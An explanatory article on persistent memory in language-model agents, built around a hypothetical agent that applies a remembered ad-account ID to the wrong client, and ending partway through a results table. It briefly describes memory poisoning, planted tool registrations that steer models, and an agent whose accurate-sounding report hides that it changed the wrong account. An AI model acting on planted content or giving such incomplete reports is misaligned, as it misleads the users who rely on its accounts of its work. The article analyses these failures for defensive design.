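# Persistent memory in language-model agents and actions on the wrong account or object

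## What is agent memory, and what is a wrong-context action?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as changing a budget or sending an email, and other software carries them out. Many agents keep notes between sessions so that the user does not have to explain her work again. Some of those notes contain an identifier, a string that refers to one specific account, project, file or other object. If the agent later uses a remembered identifier in a task about a different object, it may perform the action the user requested on the wrong object.

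### How a model that retains nothing comes to remember

A language model keeps nothing between requests. It produces each output from the text in its context window, which is everything it can take into account for that output. OpenAI's developer page *Conversation state* describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". By default, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer resends the full conversation history with every request. Developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves, and the model continues from these as it would from real ones because it has no record of what it actually wrote. Anthropic has a beta feature that keeps the conversation on its servers, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, too soon to carry over from one working day to the next.

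Remembering is therefore the job of the harness, the software around the model that assembles its context, stores its memory and executes its actions. A session is one continuous run of the agent. Persistent memory is information that the harness stores outside the model in one session and puts into the context window in a later one. Cloudflare's *Conversation state and memory*, a guide to the company's kit for building agents, shows the harness pasting stored facts as a labelled block into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. One sample fact is "User's project uses React and TypeScript." A remembered account number reaches the model the same way, as text in its context.

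*Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for an advertising trade site, divides the process into capture, storage, retrieval and maintenance. In capture, either the user explicitly asks the agent to keep something ("remember that I work in euros") or a model picks out candidates from the conversation. The harness then writes the chosen items to a file or database. It searches this store at the start of a later task, or when the agent judges that it needs the items, and copies the best matches into the context window. Maintenance covers what happens to an item between storage and retrieval, such as updating it, replacing it, letting it expire or merging it with others.

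The designs go back to at least 2023. Rijo names Generative Agents and MemGPT. In Generative Agents, researchers at Stanford and Google had 25 simulated characters keep a running record of observations and retrieve entries by recency, importance and relevance. MemGPT, a Berkeley project, moved information in and out of the context window much as an operating system moves data between main memory and disk. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024.

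*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, divides the cycle slightly differently and adds evaluation and governance as a separate operation. It also distinguishes memory from long context windows and search engines, which people confuse with it. A long context window lets a model read more text at once, and a search engine finds relevant documents, but neither determines what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts or what to delete. A harness can have both and still keep an account number long after it is needed.

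### Where the notes live

The simplest memory store is a folder of text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window and loads notes it wrote in earlier sessions. Each project has its own directory of notes with an index file. At the start of every conversation, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever limit comes first. Longer notes are in separate files that the model opens when it needs them. The notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, ongoing work, and pointers to outside systems such as an issue tracker. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period but keeps the notes until the user or the model edits or deletes them, so a note can remain after the conversation that would explain it is gone.

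A large collection of notes does not fit into a prompt, so other harnesses keep the notes in a database and search it. Similarity search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits". Cloudflare's kit uses full-text search by default but lets the developer plug in similarity search instead, and its sample code for that option gives the model the five closest entries. Similarity search is poorly suited to account numbers. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, lists exact identifiers among the items for which keyword search, alone or combined with similarity search, can work better, because a search by meaning can return something related but miss the exact match.

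Cloud companies also sell memory as a managed service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AgentCore Memory, which extracts user preferences, facts, session summaries and whole episodes from conversations. As an example of fact extraction, AWS's *Configure built-in strategies* describes a customer support agent that remembers which support ticket order #ABC-123 belongs to, so the customer doesn't have to give the order number again. Saving identifiers is therefore an intended use of the product, and a remedy that forbids it would remove part of what customers pay for.

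AWS's AgentCore Memory stores each memory under a path that the developer defines. *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* lists three predefined variables for the path: the actor (usually the end user), the session, and the extraction strategy. If the developer leaves the session out of the path, memories from all of a user's sessions are stored together. None of the three variables identifies the client or account the user was working on. AWS mentions custom variables, so a developer can add one for this, but has to think of doing so.

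### From a request to an account number

A model acts through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer describes the available tools and the form of their inputs. The model outputs a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then makes another request or finishes. If the operation concerns an advertising account, the account's ID is one of the arguments, and the model usually writes it.

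Users rarely refer to things by ID. When a user says "raise the budget by 20%", binding is the step between her words and the tool call that determines which account's budget she means. She often thinks she has already made this clear through her active selection, which is the account, project or object she has chosen for the current task, either in the interface or in words. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) describes how the reference seems obvious to the user, while the agent must infer it from incomplete metadata, conversation history and the state of external systems. Persistent memory adds another possible source of IDs.

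The two-account example, which is hypothetical, illustrates this. An employee of an advertising agency manages several clients. On day 1, she has the agent edit client A's advertising account, and the harness saves the account's ID. On day 9, in a new session, she selects client B and asks the agent to raise the daily budget by 20%.

| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Account ID | 417-220-9035 | 883-104-5562 |
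| Daily budget before the request | $500 | $80 |
| After the correct action | $500 | $96 |
| After the error | $600 | $80 |

In the error case, the agent looks up the current budget under the remembered ID, gets $500, adds 20% and writes $600. Client A's daily budget is now $100 higher than anyone intended, and client B's is unchanged. If the agent then reports that it has raised the daily budget by 20%, the report is true but omits that the budget was client A's.

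### The formal definition, and why routine checks miss the error

Suresh Babu and Indukuri give the general form of this error. They write an executed action as

$$a = \langle t, \hat{B}, x \rangle$$

where $t$ is the tool that the agent selected, $\hat{B}$ is the set of targets to which it bound the user's words, and $x$ stands for the remaining arguments, here the new amount. Let $t^*$ be the intended tool. For a request with a single target, let $\hat{e}$ be the target that the agent chose and $e^*$ the intended one. An entity binding failure is then

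$$\text{EntityBindingFailure}(a) = \mathbf{1}\left[\, t = t^* \wedge \hat{e} \neq e^* \,\right]$$

The expression equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If a request has several targets, one wrong target counts as a failure.

A wrong-context action is an entity binding failure in which the active selection determines $e^*$ and the agent's target $\hat{e}$ lies outside that selection. In the two-account example, $t$ and $t^*$ are both the budget update, $e^*$ is 883-104-5562 and $\hat{e}$ is 417-220-9035. If the agent had paused client B's advertisements instead of raising the budget, it would have chosen the wrong tool. Raising the budget of the wrong campaign inside B's account would also be an entity binding failure, but not a wrong-context action, because that campaign is within the selection.

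Some requests have no single right target. Suresh Babu and Indukuri call a reference ambiguous when more than one candidate remains plausible given the instruction and the available information about the environment. When only asking the user can settle the ambiguity, they count any concrete action as unsafe, even if it happens to hit the intended target. The two-account example has only one candidate once the active selection counts as part of the environment. An agent that stopped to ask "A or B?" in that case would be safe, but it would bother the user unnecessarily.

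The formula does not include memory, so it also equals 1 when an agent that has never stored a note confuses two clients with similar names. Carry-over, in which an identifier from one session passes into a later task where it does not belong, is one possible cause of a wrong-context action. Showing that it caused a particular error requires evidence beyond the error itself.

Compare the call that the employee wanted with the one that the agent made, for an imaginary budget tool:

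```
update_daily_budget(account_id="883-104-5562", amount_usd=96)
update_daily_budget(account_id="417-220-9035", amount_usd=600)
```

Only comparing the account ID with the active selection distinguishes the two calls. A check on tool choice would pass both, because both use the correct tool. A format check would also pass both. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a setting that restricts the model's arguments to the developer's schema, which specifies the fields a call must have and their types. This excludes a missing ID or a word in place of a number, but both calls have a well-formed ID and a number, and the arithmetic is right. The harness could also confirm that the account exists and that the employee may edit it, but client A's account would pass because she works for client A as well.

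Tests of agents can also miss actions on the wrong target when they score only the choice of tool, the validity of the call or the completion of the task. Suresh Babu and Indukuri criticize existing benchmarks for this. In their own tests, which involved no memory, agents that had to act without asking never chose a wrong tool but acted on a wrong target in about a quarter of runs.

### Neighbouring problems

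Carry-over within one user's work involves an identifier that came up in the user's own legitimate task, that the harness saved as designed, and that the user still has the right to use. Disclosure between users is an access-control failure in which one person's data reaches another who has no right to it. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false note, for instance through a web page the agent reads, to misdirect later sessions.

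Stale memory is a closer concept. It is a stored item that was true when the harness wrote it but no longer is. Whether the two-account example counts as stale memory depends on the wording of the note. "Client A's advertising account is 417-220-9035" is still true on day 9, so maintenance that looks for outdated or contradictory facts would have no reason to change it. "The user is working on account 417-220-9035" becomes stale as soon as she selects client B. "Advertising account: 417-220-9035" is ambiguous because it could mean either. It lacks a scope, which is the user, project, account and period for which it holds. Han and colleagues recommend storing scope, time and source with a fact for this kind of reason, because they think many memory failures come from putting different types of memory into a single store or summary.

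## How does an old identifier get into a new task?

On day 1 of the two-account example, the employee tells the agent, "For client A, use 417-220-9035." If the words "for client A" stayed with the number, the model could see on day 9 that the number belongs to another client. The error depends on the number being separated from those words between the sessions, which can happen when a model writes the note, when the harness stores it, or when the harness retrieves it for the new task.

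### Writing the note

Many harnesses use a language model to extract a few short notes from the conversation. The extraction prompt in *PSD* (2026) allows at most five memories per segment of conversation, each one or two sentences long, and only for "IMPORTANT and durable facts". A model that follows this prompt can write "Ad account: 417-220-9035" and leave out that the account was for client A, because the client looks like a detail of that day's work rather than a durable fact.

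Asking for complete notes helps only if the prompt specifies the right details to include. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) reproduces instructions for Mem0, an open-source memory store, that require each memory to be "self-contained with complete context". The context they list is the person's name, details such as career aspirations and hobbies, emotional states, plans and dates, which would suit a companion chatbot better than an agency with thirty clients. The instructions also restrict extraction to the user's own messages. If the employee picked client A from a menu and typed only "use 417-220-9035", the client's name would never reach the extraction model, and better summarizing could not recover it.

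Long conversations add to the problem. In tests for *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026), an extraction model that read more dialogue at once either dropped the less prominent facts or merged several into one entry, although its prompt forbade merging. The grading rubric of *MemFail* (2026), a stress test for memory systems, counts a note as a summary error if the system has "stored as an unconditional fact" something that the user qualified.

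*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such qualifications disappear. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as accepting every invitation when the user's calendar is free. Each scenario has five versions. In four of them, the user accepts the proposal in general, accepts it for a limited case ("for calls with Leah only"), accepts it and later revises it, or ignores it and changes the subject. In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The researchers spread the scenarios over simulated histories of 18 sessions, covering two to five months.

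The researchers then replayed these histories to two personal agents. Hermes reviews its memory after each session and keeps it in text files. OpenJarvis extracts facts after every turn. They tested each agent on two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-Flash, with reasoning switched off. Afterwards, they used DeepSeek-Flash to check whether each proposal appeared in the stored memories and in what form.

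| | Hermes, Qwen | Hermes, DeepSeek | OpenJarvis, Qwen | OpenJarvis, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored proposals that the agent stored | 65% | 22% | 41% | 29% |
| Share of these recorded as confirmed information or user facts | 97% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| Limited arrangements that the agent stored | 79% | 32% | 41% | 31% |
| Share of these stored with their restriction | 73% | 59% | 11% | 4% |

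Except for Hermes on Qwen, the agents did not store most of the proposals that the user ignored. When they did store one, they almost always recorded it as something the user had decided. In a separate test of four memory systems in the same study, an assistant suggested audiobooks narrated by their authors, and the user replied by asking when her passport expired. The memory system LangMem then stored that she "prefers author-narrated audiobooks". Similarly, if the agent offers to use account number 417-220-9035 by default and the employee changes the subject, the memory system may record a default that she never chose.

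The last row of the table is closer to the two-account example, because "for calls with Leah only" limits what an instruction applies to, as "for client A" does. OpenJarvis lost nearly all such restrictions. One likely reason is that it extracts facts turn by turn, so it reads the user's restriction separately from the proposal it limits.

These percentages come from synthetic conversations, and one of the two models tested was also the judge. OpenJarvis's memory service is off by default, so the researchers had to enable it. The arrangements concerned preferences, delegated tasks and conventions, never account numbers. The audit is therefore evidence that memory loses the scope of arrangements, but it did not measure whether agents acted on the wrong account or object.

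### Filing it

A memory store keeps notes apart by means of partition keys. These are labels that the harness attaches to a note when it writes it and supplies again when it searches, so that the search covers only notes with the same labels. Mem0's *Cross-Session Identity Resolution in Agent Memory* describes four. In the two-account example they might have these values:

| Key | What it stands for | Day 1, client A | Day 9, client B |
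|---|---|---|---|
| `user_id` | the person's account | employee_17 | employee_17 |
| `agent_id` | the agent's persona | ads_assistant | ads_assistant |
| `app_id` | the product | agency_web | agency_web |
| `run_id` | one session or support ticket | session_0412 | session_0420 |

Only the session key differs between the two days. The harness leaves that key out of its searches so that it can find notes from earlier sessions. Without that key, the notes on both clients are in one partition. None of the keys identifies the client account the employee has selected, and the same is true of the path variables in AWS's memory service.

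Mem0 acknowledges that its store "hands back whatever lives under the id you gave it". It gives the example of two people sharing a computer. If the developer files notes under the machine's id, one person's preference for a light editor overwrites the other's preference for a dark one, so Mem0 recommends filing notes under the person's id. At the agency, filing by person causes the problem, because one person works for both clients and the notes for both end up under the same id. The store accepts any string as an id, so a developer could use a combined key such as "employee_17:client_B".

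Mem0 is typical in this respect. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) compares how ChatGPT, Claude and Mem0 separate memories, and finds that all three tie each memory to a user and enforce this at retrieval. This protects users from one another but does not separate memories about one user's different clients. *Memanto* (2026) describes a store with one partition per agent. The store groups notes into six-hour sessions by default, but every note remains retrievable in later sessions, which is the product's main purpose.

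According to Anthropic, Claude Code derives its memory directory from the git repository, and all worktrees of that repository share the directory. A worktree is an additional working copy, which a developer might create to keep two pieces of work apart. The agency's notes on each client stay separate if each client has its own repository, but if one repository holds the scripts for all clients, a session for client B loads the notes on client A, even from a worktree created for client B. Claude Code also records when the model last wrote certain memory files, which shows how old a note is but not which client it concerns.

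The database company ClickHouse offers a memory that stores key–value pairs separately for each user. A small separate agent reads recent messages and decides what to save. ClickHouse recommends using the memory to record, among other things, which service or database the user usually queries. This is convenient for someone with one main database, but a key such as `default_database` holds only one value. If a user divides her week between two clients' databases, the key can store only one of them, and the model cannot tell from that value when she means the other.

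*Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests a memory system that keeps separate notes for everyone, for each user, for each agent, and for each pair of user and agent. In one test, users asked for a work context to stay with one agent. It appeared in the memory shown to the user's other agents in 22% of tasks with all the partitions in place, and in 95% without the partition for pairs. Without that partition, the notes that belonged in it could still go into the others, where more users or agents could see them. The test measures what reaches an agent's context, not what the agent does with it, but an agency without a partition for clients is in much the same position.

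A partition also protects only the searches that use it. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a store called AgentMemory that failed tests of scope and of separation between users. According to a later issue report, a search function shared by several parts of the program did not filter by agent.

### Fetching it

Some notes reach the model without a search. Claude Code loads its index for every task, so the model sees an account number in the index on day 9 even if the employee asks about something else. Anthropic says that when the index nears its size limit, the harness reminds the model to keep one line per entry and move the detail into separate files. This can separate a number from its scope a second time. For example, the line "Ad account: 417-220-9035" might load automatically while the explanation that the account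 belongs to client A stays in an unopened file.

Other harnesses search for notes by similarity. They rank the notes by how closely each one's embedding points in the same direction as the embedding of the request. A common measure is the cosine:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the request and $m$ is the embedding of a note. The value is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the request and the note are unrelated.

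Suppose the store holds three notes: "Ad account 417-220-9035, daily budget $500", "Wants reports as bullet points" and "Client B's new contact is Dana". The employee selects client B in the interface and types "raise the budget by 20%". The search uses only the typed words, so the first note ranks highest because it is also about a budget. Adding "client B" to the search text would raise the note about Dana, but the budget note might still rank first. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, a search for the five closest notes returns five however poor the matches are, or all three in this case. Some rankings also put outdated notes ahead of their replacements.

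*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) reports how often similarity search retrieves records about the wrong person. The test used 115 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop with 53 customers, and a store of notes from 910 earlier sessions. In 86 of the tasks, the five best matches included another customer's record. The agent did about as well with these notes as without memory, and it accessed another customer's data in one task in each condition, including the one without memory. Similarity search therefore often puts another customer's record in the context, but this does not by itself lead to a wrong action.

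Similarity search also returns many records that are related to the query but not relevant. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* describes a query to Mem0 about the dependencies of a login service. Mem0 returned 18 records, of which one was relevant, and missed the other relevant record. A more specific query found both, along with 16 irrelevant ones. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) reports that, across 3,767 queries, searching only the partition known to be right found more of the needed notes than searching the whole store. To search this way, the harness has to know which partition is right, which at the agency means passing the employee's selection to the search.

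A memory system may store the limits a user set on an instruction and still fail to retrieve them. Chen and colleagues checked whether a reader could tell from the stored notes, and then from the retrieved ones, whether the user had accepted a proposal. With A-Mem, which stores the original conversation, the reader could tell from the stored notes in 94% of cases and from the retrieved notes in none. They explain that a brief reply often lacks the topical words that a search needs. For example, "Yes, but only for client A" doesn't mention budgets or accounts, so a search about budgets finds the note that the reply was meant to limit but misses the reply. LangMem and Mem0 usually lost the information before retrieval, as a reader could tell from their stored notes in only 14% and 24% of cases, respectively.

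### The case for storing identifiers on purpose

*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (Pedada, Dhavala and Patil, 2026) gives reasons for letting an agent store identifiers, even though forbidding it could avoid this problem. Its example is an analyst who needs the same supply-chain dashboard every week and has to repeat 8 to 12 formatting rules each time. The system Pedada and colleagues built at Apple saves four kinds of material for each workspace: task instructions, summaries of the data, rules for the output, and tool configurations. The tool configurations list the available database connections and other services, their parameters and their login requirements. Pedada and colleagues argue that these settings are stable between sessions but take a lot of work to figure out again. The system discards the old conversation, the model's reasoning and the log of tool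 calls.

At the start of a session the harness builds the system prompt from the saved parts:

$$s' = s_{\text{base}} \oplus M_{\text{task}} \oplus M_{\text{tools}} \oplus M_{\text{output}}$$

The default prompt is $s_{\text{base}}$, each $M$ is one kind of saved material, and $\oplus$ joins them under headings. The summary of the data goes into the user's message. Nothing in the input marks any of this as coming from an earlier session, so the model can't distinguish a saved connection from today's instructions.

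The system was compared with an agent that had no memory and with one that received the full transcript of the earlier session. One test used 24 recurring tasks on company data, and users could explain their requirements again to the agent without memory. The other test used four public datasets, and its second session never repeated the formatting rules.

| | No memory | Full transcript | Selective memory |
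|---|---|---|---|
| Company tasks completed | 19 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Average number of user turns | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Average time | 285 s | 310 s | 68 s |
| Public-data trials completed | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

A user would notice the saving in turns, but its size is less certain than the table suggests, because in 18 of the 24 company tasks the system ran an existing program on new data and never called the model. None of the differences in completion on company tasks is statistically significant. On the public data, the advantage of selective memory over no memory is significant, but that test depended on whether the agent remembered a background colour. Pedada and colleagues did not test the four kinds of material separately, so their figures don't show how much the stored connection settings contributed. Their case for these settings rests on the argument about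 repetition, which is sensible, since an employee who has to paste a ten-digit number every morning will also sometimes paste the wrong one.

The transcript condition produced some failures that were closer to carry-over. In most of its seven failures on company tasks, the agent repeated the solution from the old transcript instead of responding to the current request. Pedada and colleagues present this as an impression, since they did not classify the failures by a protocol fixed in advance. In all four failures with the transcript on public data, the agent produced nothing.

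Saving settings by workspace would work well for the agency if each client had a separate workspace. If the agency used a single workspace for all clients, the stored connection would have the same defect as a note filed under the employee's name. An old connection could also carry over when colleagues share a workspace. A colleague who loads a shared workspace gets its saved settings and is then supposed to connect her own data source. If she forgets, her session could still point to the original one.

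### Identifiers outside the notes

An old identifier can survive even if the harness deletes every note. Harnesses also keep a registry, which links each tool's name to the code that runs when the model calls it. Suppose the harness registers a tool called `update_budget` on day 1 with client A's account as a built-in default, and the registration is still in force on day 9. If the model then calls the tool with an amount but no account ID, the code fills in client A's. Searching the memory would not reveal the cause, because the default is stored in the tool's registration.

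Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, gives a formal account of such leftovers. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be a set of names, $\mathcal{H}$ the pieces of code that can run, $\mathcal{V}$ a set of events such as a tool's reply, and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of contexts such as sessions. A persistent semantic entity is a triple $(N, T, P)$ with

$$N: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{H}, \qquad T: \mathcal{V} \to 2^{\mathcal{S}}, \qquad P: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{C} \to 2^{\mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{C}}$$

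Name binding, $N$, determines which code a name runs. Event triggering, $T$, determines which names an event activates. Propagation, $P$, takes a name active in one context and gives the names and contexts it activates next. The entity persists if some name $s$ carries over from a context $c_1$ to a different context $c_2$, that is, if $(s, c_2) \in P(s, c_1)$. In Wang's example, one agent registers a data-cleaning tool with a preference for dates like 2026-10-07. A second agent later calls the tool by the same name and expects American dates but gets the first agent's format, while an ordinary log records only a successful call.

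To measure how susceptible models are, Wang introduced false facts, preferences, instructions and personas through prompts, tools registered under legitimate names (name binding), and rules that certain words activated. The false content affected 20% to 100% of trials across 20 models, with a median of 70%. Wang then switched the three mechanisms on and off in two of the models. Name binding alone affected 95% of trials on Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite and 45% on Llama-3.1-8B, and without it the rate was zero. Wang notes that the zero rate is partly a product of the experiment's design, because removing the binding also removes the route the content takes into the model.

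Whether injected content persisted depended on what kind it was. On Llama-3.1-8B, injected preferences and instructions still affected all ten runs after ten turns of conversation, but the model always rejected the false claim that Lyon is the capital of France. Two Qwen models kept the false facts. Wang suggests that a model can correct a falsehood if it learned the right answer in training. Training doesn't teach it which account belongs to which client, so a wrong account number would probably persist like a preference.

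But all ten turns took place within one conversation. For persistence across sessions, Wang offers only an untested scenario based on the documented design of AutoGPT, an early agent program. The rates measure how readily models go along with planted content, so they can't be used to estimate how often a forgotten registration misdirects a real agent.

### What the model reads on day 9

In the two-account example the cause is an ordinary note. When the employee asks for the higher budget, the harness puts together this text:

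```
You manage advertising accounts for an agency.
Carry out the request with the tools below.

TOOLS
get_daily_budget(account_id)
update_daily_budget(account_id, amount_usd)

REMEMBERED FROM EARLIER SESSIONS
- Works at an advertising agency
- Wants amounts in US dollars
- Ad account: 417-220-9035

SELECTED CLIENT
Client B

REQUEST
Raise the daily budget by 20%.
```

Both tools need an account ID, and the text contains only one. It belongs to client A, but the words linking it to client A were lost on day 1. Client B appears only by name, because this harness passes on the menu label but not the account ID. If it also passed on client B's ID, 883-104-5562, the model would have two IDs to choose from.

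## Why does the agent use the remembered identifier when the user has selected another?

On day 9, the model has client B's name but only client A's account number, so it uses that number. The same wrong call has two other possible causes, and each of the three needs a different fix. The harness may not pass the selection to the model, or it may supply client B's ID as well and the model may still write client A's.

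### What the model can see of the selection

Suppose the employee picks client B from a menu and the harness forwards only what she types. The model's context then contains a request to raise the budget and a note with an account number, but nothing about client B. Using that number is reasonable, and it is how memory is meant to work for a user with one account. The error should therefore occur in nearly every run and with any model, unless the model asks which account to use. The change should also go to client A's account, the one in the note, whichever client the employee selects. An instruction to respect the selected client wouldn't help, because the context doesn't show which client that is. The developer has to make the harness include the selection in the context.

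If the selection arrives as a bare name, as in the day 9 text, the model could still avoid the error by asking the user whose account number it has remembered, since the note doesn't name the client, or by looking up client B's account if it had a tool for that. The error should become rarer if the developer adds such a tool or if the note names client A. It should nearly vanish if the harness sends client B's ID along with the name, which is also the simplest fix because the software behind the menu usually has the ID already.

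If the harness supplies the selected number, 883-104-5562, and the model still writes the old one, 417-220-9035, missing information can't explain the error. The error should then vary between models and between runs, and depend on the note's wording and position in the context. More information about client B would help little. The developer can instead keep the old number out of the context, label it with its owner, or have the harness compare the finished call with the user's selection.

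A developer should read the text that the harness sent to tell these situations apart before blaming the model. Only when that text contains both the remembered ID and the selected one is there a question about the model's behaviour: why would it follow older information when newer information is available? Most research on this question uses facts about people's lives and preferences instead of account numbers.

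### Noticing a change and still acting on the old fact

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which something a user said has stopped being true. A language model invents a person and a statement, for instance that the user lives in Seattle. Another model then writes a later statement that makes the first one untrue without contradicting it openly, for instance that the user is setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. If $m_n$ is the new statement, $v_o(a)$ the old value of an attribute $a$ such as the user's city, and $\mathcal{K}$ general knowledge about the world, the condition is

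$$m_n \models_{\mathcal{K}} \neg v_o(a)$$

In words, the new statement and general knowledge together imply that the old value no longer holds. No later message may say so outright.

In half of the scenarios, both statements concern the same attribute, as with Seattle and Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as when a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. A model filtered the pairs, and the researchers then turned each statement into a conversation. They placed the two conversations in a history of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments), mostly about other things. Human experts then reviewed and edited the generated scenarios.

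The researchers asked three kinds of question about each scenario:

- **State resolution (SR)** asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for instance whether the user still cycles to work.
- **Premise resistance (PR)** takes the old fact for granted, for instance by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- **Implicit policy adaptation (IPA)** mentions neither statement but needs the new one for a good answer, for instance a request for this week's commute plan.

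IPA is closest to the two-account example, because "raise the daily budget by 20%" names neither client. The table gives the share of answers that another language model judged correct. The last three rows are for memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to answer.

| | SR, same attribute | SR, other attribute | PR, same attribute | PR, other attribute | IPA, same attribute | IPA, other attribute | Overall |
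|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| Mem0 | 17.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 22.0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
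| CUPMEM | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

A model can recognize that a fact has changed and still fail to act on the change. When the old and new statements concerned the same attribute, Qwen3.5-27B recognized in 76% of scenarios that the old fact no longer held, but it gave suitable advice in only 39%. Almost every system failed when the question presupposed the old fact. The newest model tested, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, so current models may do better.

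The search in LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems, favours the old statement when a question mentions the old fact. On such questions, labelled SR, it ranked the old statement first in 88% of cases and the new one first in only 5%. A search for "budget" would favour a note about client A's budget for the same reason. But ranking explains only part of the errors. On IPA questions, the search ranked the old statement first in only 26% of cases and found the new one in its top 20 results in 68%. Even when the search found the new statement, the model answered 79% of these questions wrongly.

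LightMem could also have updated the old statement earlier, when it stored the new one. The three existing notes it retrieved for comparison included the old statement in 61% of cases, but it marked only 3% of those old notes as needing an update, so the old statement usually stayed in memory alongside the new one.

In two Qwen models, Chao and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it computes its output. On IPA questions, correct answers tended to go with more attention to the newer conversation relative to the older one. The models showed little sign of comparing the two conversations before answering. The samples were small, with at most 20 scenarios per group, and the researchers note that the pattern does not establish a cause.

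Their prototype, CUPMEM, deals with conflicts when new information arrives instead of leaving them for the model to resolve later. A model extracts possible changes from each new session and looks for stored facts they might affect, including facts about other attributes. For each fact, it decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown. Only active facts can then support an answer. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the IPA scores remained at 32% and 43%. CUPMEM also depends on a fixed list of attributes and costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

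At the agency, a system like CUPMEM could help only with notes that become outdated when the employee switches clients, not with a correct note of client A's account number.

### Depending on a fact without stating it

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) offers an explanation for the low IPA scores. In its example, a user who has moved from Seattle to Austin asks for weekend ideas, and the draft answer still relies on Seattle. The draft can do this without saying "you live in Seattle", so a checker that looks for false claims about the user may find none.

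They define dependence by what would happen if the fact were different. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the current value of attribute $a$. The set of attributes on which a draft $d$ depends is then

$$\text{Dep}(d) = \{\, a : \text{changing } \sigma(a) \text{ would change the substance of } d \,\}$$

The draft often mentions only some of the attributes in this set. When Sun and He had GPT-5.5 list the assumptions in draft answers, it found the outdated one in 88% of SR cases and all PR cases, but only 38% of IPA cases. Adding examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the IPA figure to 13%.

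The wrong call in the two-account example contains a dependency of each kind:

```
update_daily_budget(account_id="417-220-9035", amount_usd=600)
```

The account ID is visible, so a program can compare it with the selection. The amount also depends on client A, because the agent calculated it from client A's $500 budget, but a program can't tell that from "600" alone. If a safeguard corrected only the ID, client B's budget would go from $80 to $600 instead of $96. The agent has to redo the work, starting with the lookup of the current budget.

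Sun and He's remedy, StateAuditor, also checks in the opposite direction. It lists the facts about the user that have changed, tests the draft against each one, and has a model rewrite the draft where necessary. A version that did only this scored 68.6% on STALE's questions, compared with 39.5% for the unrevised drafts. The final version must also identify a specific change from an old value to a new one and find dated evidence for both. It scored 73.6%, a gain of 5 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.2). A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without that step, scored 69.2%, so extra computing alone does not explain the gain.

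The audit costs about $0.34 per scenario. In tests where there was nothing to correct, the full version rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. A version limited to repairs rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the method did not improve accuracy.

### Applying a true note in the wrong place

Tests of outdated facts don't cover notes that are still true but belong to another client. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this case with a task called Contextual Scope Control. In one of its examples, a user likes concise writing, but a team report has detailed requirements that the agent should follow instead. The user still has this preference, but it doesn't apply to the report.

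They call the failure memory-induced sycophancy. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy, but here the sycophancy rate is the share of responses that follow a memory when they should not. The table below gives the rates for the scope task.

| How the model received the history | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 24.7% | 17.0% |
| Plain similarity search | 36.7% | 19.3% |
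| Mem0 | 27.0% | 21.0% |
| A-Mem | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| LightMem | 23.3% | 19.7% |
| MemGPT | 51.7% | 21.7% |
| MemoryBank | 43.3% | 17.7% |
| SuperMemory | 57.0% | 19.0% |

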